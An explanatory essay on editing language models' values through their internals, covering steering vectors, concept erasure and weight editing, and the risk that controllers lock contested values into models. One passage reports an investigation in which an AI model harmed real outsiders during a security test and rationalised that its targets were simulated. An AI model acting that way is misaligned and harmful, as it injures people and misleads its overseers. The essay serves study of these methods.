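# Interpretability-based value editing and the risk of locking in controllers' values

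## Values inside a language model and what editing them means

Interpretability-based value editing means changing what a language model tends to favour by altering the numbers inside it, with some knowledge of what those numbers do. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out those mechanisms. They list editing a model's internals "to better suit our needs" among the field's goals.

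The difficult question is who gets to edit a model's values. A method that removes a disposition to deceive might also let whoever uses it lock a political or moral outlook into a system that millions of people consult. Judging either possibility requires some idea of what is inside a model and what it could mean for a model to have values.

### Where a concept sits in a model

A model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how it computes. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each text it processes. The model does this computation in a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position.

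Both components read from a shared running state, the residual stream, and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the state after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 encodes the input text and every later term is what one component contributed. At each position in the text the state is a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them in one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The additive form matters for editing. A researcher can add a term of their own to the sum, and the later layers will compute with the total.

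A single number in a model's activations rarely stands for a single concept, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field therefore works with directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. The projection of the model's state onto φ then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the state shifts behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that the whole state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. The evidence favours the weak version, which covers only some concepts. Simple linear methods succeed on many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that curve or spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues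 treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. They caution that a direction that turns refusal of harmful requests up or down need not be the only way the model represents refusal. There is no obvious reason why fairness or loyalty should be simpler.

Researchers often use two tools to find directions, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict some property of the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept. They have extracted millions of features from large models this way, but many may have no causal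 role in what the model does. If a feature is labelled "fairness", the label is a guess until an experimenter changes the feature and the output changes to match.

### What could count as a model's values

Here, a model value is a model's stable tendency to favour some outcomes, reasons or viewpoints over others across situations. Researchers cannot observe this tendency directly, so they have inferred it from at least four kinds of behaviour.

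The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire. Psychologists use instruments such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks people how much they resemble a series of short portraits, and a model can fill it in too. Political surveys with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" work in the same way. The format can distort the result, for instance through a bias towards agreeing, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models mimic ideology, also collects open-text answers, which are closer to ordinary use. Other evidence comes from the reasons a model gives in free text, the choices it makes in dilemmas where two values conflict, and what it does when it acts as an agent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) moves towards the last of these by requiring twenty models to perform the tasks they choose, so that their choices have consequences.

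These measures can disagree badly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and generated possible actions for each, which they arranged into 15,000 four-option questions. Each action expressed one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, tradition or power. Ten models from American and Chinese developers answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which gave each model two profiles of ten value scores. The two profiles had an average correlation of 0.32, where a figure close to 1 would mean that models chose as their questionnaire answers suggest. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so people show a similar gap, and the result is not evidence that models are especially insincere. Still, someone who infers a model's values from a questionnaire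 will often predict its advice wrongly. Rewording the prompt also changed the questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for the scenarios.

Some of the gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' abstract rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. When the abstract questions forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, correlated at about 0.2. When the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only firm preferences remained in the abstract ranking. But when the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they chose neutral answers so often that few preferences were left to rank. In the abstract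 comparisons, models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Models may therefore have no settled preference between many pairs of values. For those pairs, an edit that produces a firm ranking would create a preference rather than change an existing one.

Asking a model to reason first does not reliably make it act on the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which covers 4,941 scenarios, reports that the dialogue models write diverges from their stated values even when they reason explicitly in between. The most serious mismatch is between what models say and what they do. After an AI model acted against real outsiders during a security test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation with several models for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Most of the models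 often went ahead with a harmful act even though, when asked separately, they said that it would hurt real people in those circumstances. An edit could correct a model's answer to such a question without changing how it acts, so any report of a successful value edit has to be read together with how success was measured.

### How developers already set values

Developers can give a model values without interpretability. They do it first through training data, since a model picks up tendencies from the text it learns to predict. They then apply preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the training process makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers write down what they are aiming for, as Anthropic does in its published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Mahajan and colleagues review evidence that such documents contain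 contradictions and gaps, which leave much of the choice between principles to annotators and training algorithms. Finally, a business or individual that deploys a model can put a standing instruction, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation.

A system prompt is easy to write but unreliable for this purpose. When Mahajan and colleagues gave models a prompt listing their own stated ranking of the 16 values, the match with their choices seldom improved and often got worse. A prompt also doesn't simply activate what a model learned in training. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for residual stream directions associated with each of Schwartz's ten values, both when a system prompt asked for the value and when a model expressed it unprompted. The two directions for each value overlapped in every layer but were not identical. The part specific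 to prompts strengthened obedience to instructions in general, even in tasks unrelated to values, while the part specific to training was associated with more varied wording. A value such as tradition may therefore have at least two directions, and it matters which one an editor has found.

A value edit is a change to a model's activations or weights that someone makes, using knowledge of the model's internals, to alter a model value. Preference training also changes weights, but an algorithm determines the changes from feedback on outputs, and no one has to know what any weight does. A system prompt also changes activations, but only through text in the model's input. An editor directly chooses what to change and where, whether by adding a direction to the activations, removing the information that makes a concept readable, or rewriting selected weights. This requires access to the model's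 internals, which a developer has but an ordinary customer of a closed model does not. Editing may also take far less data and computing than another round of training. Like training, it leaves no plain-language instruction for a user to find.

### The cheese vector

The phrase "value editing" dates from early 2023 and was first applied to a maze-solving program, not a language model. Langosco and colleagues had used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train small networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In the network that later became the main one studied, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner during training. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. This is a small example of misalignment, in which a model pursues an aim that its developers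 did not intend.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network's internal activations. The network has 3.5 million weights, and about halfway through it computes 32,768 activations, in 128 channels that each form a 16-by-16 grid. Eleven channels tracked where the cheese was. To test this, the researchers replaced those channels' activations with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching spot. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit, however, which indicates that the network had other cheese-seeking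 mechanisms that the team had not found.

Alex Turner, a member of the team, described a cruder method in a March 2023 post. It takes the network's activations on a maze with cheese and subtracts its activations on the same maze without cheese. In his toy example, which has only two activations, they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the "cheese vector" is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the activations would normally be (0, 0) later, elsewhere in the maze, subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the network continues its computation from those values. In the real network the vector had 32,768 entries, and subtracting it made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. This is trivial at the starting square, where the subtraction just restores the cheese-free activations, but surprisingly, the same vector kept working after the mouse had moved.

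Turner then built a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one of which had a path reaching further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse towards that corner, often in other mazes too. It also combined with the cheese vector, so an experimenter could apply either or both. In the main network, however, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector hardly reduced its tendency to head for the corner. Turner could not explain these asymmetries. Adding the top-right vector too strongly disrupted the mouse's behaviour altogether.

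From this he argued for what he called the algebraic value editing conjecture, which holds that simple additions of this sort can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model". One might, for example, subtract activations on not-nice completions from activations on nice ones and add the resulting "niceness vector" to a language model. Turner first put the probability that such edits could quickly change what influences a language model's decisions at 60 per cent, then lowered it to 35, and had raised it to 65 by 9 March. Researchers soon tried the idea on language models, where the added direction became known as a steering vector.

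A commenter on the post suggested that the top-right vector changes what the network perceives and leaves its values alone, a difficulty that remains unresolved. The mouse may always have valued going up, going right and reaching cheese, with a score of roughly x + y + 10 for finding the cheese. The vector comes from comparing a maze that has a path to the corner with one that doesn't, so adding it could make the network register a path that does not exist, which the mouse would then try to follow because of its existing values. This would also explain the odd failure of subtraction to have an effect, since there was no path signal to remove. Another commenter was less convinced, and said that subtraction should have had an effect if the edit changed some later quantity, such as an overall pull towards the corner, and that edits at later layers might settle the question. The existing evidence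 could not settle it, because the team had chosen the layer by trying all of them and keeping the one where something interesting happened.

Turner defended himself partly by defining "wants X" to mean only that something influences the network, in context, to steer towards X. Under that definition, a false belief about a path can be part of a want. The distinction between beliefs and wants matters little for a mouse in a maze but a great deal for a capable model, because the same belief leads to different conduct in different circumstances. Suppose an edit makes a model stop deceiving people. The edit may have weakened a tendency to deceive, or it may have made the model believe that every conversation is a test in which deception would be caught. The model would behave the same way in both cases until it met overwhelming evidence that no one was watching. The same ambiguity arose over misconduct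 in the Järviniemi investigation, where the central model often asserted, on bad grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It is not obvious whether to call that a faulty belief or a faulty value, and an editor would have to decide which to change.

### Controllers and contested values

Whether an edit is welcome depends on who makes it and what it changes. A controller is any party able to decide what values a deployed model has. This is usually the developer, but it can also be a state that can compel the developer or an insider with access to the weights. A contested value is one on which informed people or societies disagree, such as how much tradition should count against personal freedom. Almost everyone agrees, however, that a model should not help someone poison another person. The line between contested and uncontested values is unclear, and a controller has an incentive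 to describe its own contested values as common sense.

Language models already have values on contested questions before anyone edits them. Huang and colleagues compared the values behind the choices of ten American and Chinese models, and every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that human spread may be noise, because each person answered only about a hundred questions. The human average was also very close to the models'. Still, none of the ten models would have shared the priorities of a person far from that average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and ordinary training had made them this uniform.

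Editing would add the ability to change one value in a finished model while leaving the rest in place. Developers could use this precision to prevent misalignment by removing dangerous dispositions that ordinary training misses or creates. A controller could also use it to entrench its own answer to a contested question, perhaps for long enough to count as lock-in, a state of affairs that will very probably persist for a very long time. Which effect is larger depends first on whether editing can be this precise.

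## Setting a value by adding a steering vector

The simplest value edit adds a steering vector to a language model's activations while it writes, using the same method as the cheese vector. This doesn't change the weights, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the editor stops adding the vector.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the value is tradition. The editor first writes pairs of texts that differ in that value, for instance one in which a family keeps an old wedding custom and one in which the same family drops it. The editor runs the model on each text and records the residual stream at one layer, either at the last position or averaged over all positions. Averaging the states for each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector v. From then on, whenever the model generates text, the editor replaces the state h at the chosen layer with

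h′ = h + αv

and the later layers compute from h′. The number α is the dose. A positive α strengthens the value and a negative one weakens it.

For example, suppose each of the model's states is three numbers. Its states on two texts that favour tradition are (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 3). Its states on two texts that reject tradition are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), which average (1, 2, 1). Then v = (3, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 2), a vector of length 3. When a user asks for advice about a wedding, the model's state is h = (1, 2, 0). Multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so h has no component along v. Adding αv to h with α = 1 gives (3, 1, 2), which is close to the average for the texts that favour tradition, and α = −1 gives (−1, 3, −2).

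With α = 10, the state becomes (21, −8, 20). Its length is about 30, while none of the four recorded states was longer than 4.6, so the later layers receive an input quite unlike their usual one. The state's direction also now depends very little on the user's question. Before steering, the state for a second question, (1, 0, −1), has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the first question's state, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. Steering with α = 10 changes the second state to (21, −10, 19) and raises the similarity to 0.997. Because a transformer rescales its state before each component processes it, the later layers receive almost the same input for both questions.

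Editors therefore look for the greatest steering strength that doesn't reduce a model's competence too much. Han and colleagues tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 10 and kept the highest that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by fewer than five points. For Qwen2.5-7B this was 4. The five-point cut-off is a judgement about how much competence to give up for a value.

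### Four ways to find the direction

Subtracting averages works if the two groups of texts differ only in the value. Any other consistent difference also ends up in v. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent words in the first group, 22 were missing from the other group's list, including "online", "digital" and "financial". A vector built from those texts would partly steer towards computers and money. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each text that expressed security, keeping the setting and sentence structure but reversing the behaviour. This left only 8 distinctive words, including "safe" and "secure".

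An editor can instead take the difference within each pair and use principal component analysis to find the single line along which these differences are largest. This assumes that the value is the main difference within the pairs. If the two members of each pair differ more in tone than in tradition, the result is a tone vector. The analysis also doesn't show which direction along the line strengthens the value, so the editor has to try both.

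A third approach trains a probe to separate the two groups and uses the probe's weights as the direction. This assumes that a direction good for reading a value is also good for changing it, but a probe can separate the groups with information that the model never uses.

Finally, an editor can search a sparse autoencoder's features for one that seems to match the value and add that feature's direction. The editor is then assuming that the autoencoder has learned such a feature and that the feature's label is right. The best-known case, which had nothing to do with values, is Golden Gate Claude, a model Anthropic briefly released in May 2024. It constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the effect with open models in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*.

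### Giving the smallest dose that works

A fixed α pushes every state equally hard, including those that already express the value. The method of Jin and colleagues, called ConVA, calculates a dose for each state. Its probe gives a state h the probability

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

of expressing the value, where training sets the direction w and the number b. The steering vector v is w divided by its length, ‖w‖. If the editor wants the probability to reach P₀, the smallest sufficient dose is

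ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

In the toy example, let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1. The state (1, 2, 0) then has a probability of 0.27. For a target of 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.2, so ε = (2.2 − 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.07. This moves the state about a third as far as α = 1 did, because v now has length 1. The method leaves a state unchanged if its probability is already above 0.9.

ConVA also has a gate, a separate text classifier that switches the edit off if the user's question does not seem to involve values. Otherwise, the edit applies at every layer where the probe is accurate enough, except the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

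Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values. In a smaller comparison, three human raters judged that 79 to 87 per cent of ConVA's answers put the intended value first. The figures were 47 to 52 per cent for ordinary mean-difference steering and 30 to 43 per cent for a prompt asking the model to play someone with that value. Nearly all of ConVA's answers were fluent, compared with about 85 per cent for mean-difference steering.

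ConVA's good record depends on its gate, a classifier that decides which questions involve values. On four MMLU subjects, the unedited model scored 47.6 per cent and the gated one 45.5. Without the gate, the score fell to 27.2, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Deciding which questions involve values leaves a lot of room for judgement. Jin and colleagues, for example, counted business ethics among the subjects unrelated to any of the ten values.

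A system prompt could not easily undo the edit. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. That is useful if the value is honesty and a user is trying to talk the model out of it, but it looks less benign if the value is contested. One test question is whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. The unedited model gives pros and cons, but the edited one answers that it is important "to honor and cherish these celebrations". A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the model had ever been even-handed.

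ConVA succeeded least often with the value "power". In early trials, Jin and colleagues also struggled to give a model several values at chosen strengths, which is closer to what a developer would want than maximising a single value.

### What moves along with the value

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on moral values in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they collected about 200 short scenarios, plus a similar set about social conventions for comparison, and built vectors by subtracting averages. They did this in fourteen models: seven base models, trained only to predict text, and the version of each that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The models then filled in a moral foundations questionnaire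 while the vectors were active.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose in nearly a straight line as Yu and colleagues added more of the vector, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. Some of this regularity comes from the design, because they chose the layer for each combination by how closely the scores followed the amount added. Questionnaire scores also predict a model's advice poorly, as Huang and colleagues found with Schwartz's values. Still, the vectors could raise or lower scores on nearly every model tested, which is strong evidence that they affect moral answers and do not merely correlate with them.

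For each foundation, Yu and colleagues then built a second vector by adding together the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest in direction to the original vector. In 17 of 20 cases, the new vector moved the questionnaire score more than the original had. This is encouraging for anyone who wants finer control, but it doesn't independently confirm that the original vectors captured the right concept, because the team used those vectors to choose the features.

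The foundations were already distinguishable in the base models. Further training changed how easily they could be steered, but the change differed by developer. The Qwen base models were two to four times as steerable as their instruction-trained versions. In contrast, further training raised the effect of a given dose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. Ordinary training can evidently make a later value edit much easier or much harder, intentionally or not.

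Steering a moral foundation also shifted the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and to a question about political ideology, which the vectors were not built to change. The shifts followed a pattern found in research on people, where concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity tends to go with conservatism. An editor who wants a model to show more respect for authority may therefore also make it more conservative. One could call this a flaw in the vector, or say that the model has learned how these values go together in human writing and that the edit preserves the connection. Because the evidence on ideology comes from a single question, it is better evidence that the spillover exists than of how large it is.

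Questionnaires don't show whether steering changes decisions. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V* with ten values, including patriotism, equality, individualism and courage, in six open models of up to nine billion weights. They trained probes only on abstract discussions of each value, then steered along the probes' directions in three tasks. The model had to judge whether an abstract description concerned the value, judge whether a concrete event did, or choose between two actions in a situation where the value was at stake. Steering shifted the judgements about events and the choices between actions, but had no significant effect on the abstract judgements. It stopped working when it was too strong.

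Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside a model. Their own analysis also supports a more mundane explanation. They had removed the concrete cases on which a model was already nearly certain, so the remaining answers started at around 50 per cent and had room to move. On almost all the abstract cases, the model was already close to certain one way or the other. Under either explanation, an edited model could describe equality just as it did before yet choose differently when equality is at stake, so asking it what it means by equality would not reveal the change.

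### Larger models and other languages

Steering matters more if it works for many values in large models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for 512 concepts in some of the largest open models. Their method uses a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns which patterns in its input matter for a prediction. To find the concept "conspiracy theorist", for example, they trained it on a model's activations for 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated prompts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They then shifted the model's activations along the patterns the algorithm had found.

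The team reports that newer and larger models were more steerable, that vectors for different concepts could be combined, and that steering sometimes improved performance more than prompting did. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples. The same method could increase political bias, and one steered model claimed that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. The researchers could not test the method on closed models such as Claude.

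Few of the 512 concepts are values in the sense used here. Most are fears, moods, kinds of expert, famous people or favourite places, such as a fear of buttons or a fondness for Boston. A model may not give up a moral position as readily as it takes up a liking for a city. *Do No Harm* steered two versions of Llama 70B on questions about utilitarian ethics and found the newer version particularly hard to steer. Reversing the emphasis of a dilemma changed both the model's behaviour and how easily it could be steered. Together with the results on Qwen, this suggests that greater size may make models easier to steer in general, while some kinds of training may make particular moral positions harder to shift.

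The evidence on transfer between languages is more consistent. The *Science* team found that its vectors transferred well between languages, including Chinese and Hindi. Han and colleagues extracted value vectors from English conversations and tested them with Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The vectors for values that a model expresses unprompted raised scores on the questionnaire's six-point scale by an average of 1.86 points in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) similarly found that transfer worsens as a model's representations of two languages become less alike.

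*From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much of a steering vector is specific to one language, using vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts built from matched stories in five languages. It found a Mandarin-specific component 9 to 12 per cent as long as the shared vector. This component is small, but large enough to clearly distinguish the concept differences in Mandarin stories from those in the other languages. A controller's edit made in English would therefore change a model's values for speakers of many languages at once, though somewhat less strongly in some languages. The societies those speakers live in may differ over the value far more than the model's activations differ between languages.

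### Values expressed unprompted and on request

An editor who wants a steering vector for tradition has to choose whether to collect examples from prompted or unprompted answers, because the two give different directions. Han and colleagues built both kinds of vector by running 26,334 questions from real users through each model twice, once with no system prompt and once with an instruction to prize the value. A second model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers then subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did.

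On the questionnaire, the vector from prompted answers raised scores by an average of 2.21 points across the five languages, compared with 1.74 for the unprompted vector. When the models answered in their own words and a judge scored them from 0 to 10, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.04 and 0.98, and much smaller relative to the scale.

The researchers then removed from each vector whatever it shared with the other. If u is the unprompted vector and p the prompted one, what remains of u is

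u − ((u·p) / (p·p)) p

This remainder raised questionnaire scores by only 0.47 points and lowered them in Korean, while the corresponding remainder of p still raised them by 1.62. Most of the unprompted vector's influence therefore comes from the part the two vectors share, but the prompted vector has a second source of influence, which includes the general push to obey instructions. An editor who uses prompted examples to make a model more traditional may thus also make it more compliant with whoever writes its system prompt.

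Models steered towards achievement with the prompted vector also tended to use words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while those steered with the unprompted vector often used "work", "project" and "high". Answers from the unprompted vector are more natural, and probably harder for a reader to recognise as the result of an edit. If a model picked up an unwanted value in training, subtracting a vector built from prompted answers may leave part of that value in place, so an editor would need to check the model's behaviour without any prompt.

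### Why not just train the model?

Many engineers are sceptical of steering as a way to control a finished product. A developer who wants a certain behaviour can train the model on examples of it, and data and computation then determine the necessary changes. Steering adjusts activations by hand, so it depends on the editor's guess about which direction matters. Progress in AI has usually come from methods that rely on data and computation.

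One reply is that training does not always produce what the developer wanted, as the maze-solving mouse showed, while a steering vector specifies the change using concepts the model has already learned. This is somewhat persuasive for values that are hard to capture in examples. But a vector built from contrasting texts also depends on examples, and like training, it can pick up the wrong concept, as happened with security.

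Another reply is that steering vectors can work better than fine-tuning when there is little data. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, can change millions or billions of weights and so has many ways to fit the quirks of a hundred texts, whereas a steering vector only adds a direction. ConVA needs just 100 pairs of texts, and in automated ratings it controlled values better than fine-tuning on the same amount of data or more. This is weak evidence about large developers, which can get far more examples.

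A developer can also ask for a value in the prompt instead of steering. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared written instructions with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses features automatically, on ten goals and two sizes of Llama. Instructions gave about the best results overall. Auto Steer produced less of the desired behaviour than instructions did and made the answers less coherent, although combining the two had the largest effect. ConVA did much better than prompting, but it was tested on different goals and against a simple role-play instruction. Neither result shows which method is better in general, and a developer that can write a good prompt should probably try that first.

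Steering is best suited to adjusting a value quickly, varying its strength between users, or switching it off again. Researchers also use it to audit models for dangerous dispositions. It suits people with little money, since anyone with an open model's weights can find a vector in minutes, whereas broad retraining takes data and computing power that few have. These low requirements would also make an unauthorised edit easier for an insider with access to a closed model's weights.

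A developer can also build steering into the model itself. Adding the same αv at every position is mathematically equivalent to adding a constant, called a bias, to the output of the preceding layer. Once the developer has chosen α, it can store that constant with the weights, and every copy of the model will then apply the edit without extra steering code.

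## Erasing concepts and rewriting weights

A steering vector adds something to a model's activations. An editor can also remove information from them, or change the weights so that every copy of the model computes differently from then on. Removing a concept, removing facts and removing a preference have very different effects, though people tend to describe both methods as removing something from a model.

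### Making a concept unreadable

Concept erasure removes the information in a model's activations that a classifier could use to tell whether a concept is present. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines success precisely for linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, as most probes do. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower average loss, or penalty for bad predictions, than a constant guess can achieve. The definition covers every convex loss, which is one where the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Most probes minimise such a loss in training.

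Activations linearly guard a concept when no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Suppose that texts favouring tradition and texts rejecting it share the average activation m. A linear classifier's average prediction for each class is then its prediction for m. Because the loss is convex, its average loss on each class is at least the loss it would get by making that prediction for every text in the class. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to do better.

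Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In between, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept. For a concept with only two classes, and activations that vary in every direction, the formula reduces to

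r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and δ is the difference between the two class averages. This δ is the simplest steering vector for the concept. Steering moves every state the same distance along it, whereas LEACE moves each state by a different amount, which depends on how strongly the state points to one class or the other.

For example, suppose each state is two numbers. Two texts that favour tradition have the states (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which average (1, 1), and two that reject it have (0, −1) and (−2, −1), which average (−1, −1). Then δ = (2, 2), μ = (0, 0), and the formula gives r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂, 0). The first pair becomes (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the second becomes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both now average (0, 0). The mean squared distance moved is 2. A more obvious edit, subtracting each state's component along δ, also makes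 the averages equal, but its mean squared distance is 3.25 because it doesn't account for the two numbers' tendency to rise together.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they erased gender from the model's activations, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the activations fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the typical gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

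Erasing a concept at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore work through the model in order, fitting LEACE at each layer to activations that have already passed through the earlier erasures, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference. The model evidently relies on part-of-speech information. Grammar is a very broad target, however, and they left open whether scrubbing a narrower concept changes behaviour as one would expect.

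### What survives linear erasure

In the tradition example, a probe that squares the first number can still separate the two groups perfectly, since it gets 4 for one group and 1 for the other. Even without squaring, a cut-off at 1.5 classifies three of the four texts correctly, because the guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy. The later layers of a language model contain nonlinear steps, so a concept that no linear probe can find may still affect what the model writes.

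He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes from four vision models' activations on photographs of faces, then tried to recover those attributes. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. On new images, a linear probe scored about 0.54 to 0.55 and a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. These are not language models, but the guarantee is the same for any activations. A developer who checks an erasure with a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser will therefore get a perfect result, even if the attribute can still be recovered in other ways.

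Correlated concepts cause a further problem. Suppose an editor wants to erase religion from a model but keep tradition, and the two tend to occur together. A proof by He and colleagues shows that erasing religion across all texts must either destroy all the linear information about tradition or leave religion linearly readable among texts that agree about tradition. Their example was chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Erasing the tube concept reduced a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with a score of 0.77. Values are correlated in much the same way, as steering the moral foundations showed.

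It is probably infeasible to stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an erased concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can do this without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the information in encrypted form.

### Concept, knowledge and attitude

The concept of consent lets a model distinguish a patient who agreed to an operation from one who did not. Knowledge about consent includes the rules for medical trials and the history behind them. The model's attitude towards consent is how much weight it gives consent when it advises or acts. Only the attitude is a model value, but an editor might remove any of the three, or try to change the attitude by removing the concept or the knowledge.

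LEACE is aimed at the concept. Methods for removing knowledge usually go by the name of unlearning, and many of them retrain the model on the material it is supposed to forget. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the weights directly instead. Their method, PISCES, starts from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum

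MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

in which the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the text, while the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are stored in the weights. A sparse autoencoder splits each stored vector into features. The researchers select the features that promote words connected with the target, such as Harry Potter, set them to negative values and rebuild the vector without them. The edited Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, kept only 14 per cent of its original accuracy on questions about the target, but 84 per cent on similar topics. MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts, reduced accuracy on the target to 16 per cent but left only 38 per cent on similar topics. Knowledge of a subject is evidently more than a list of facts that an editor can work through.

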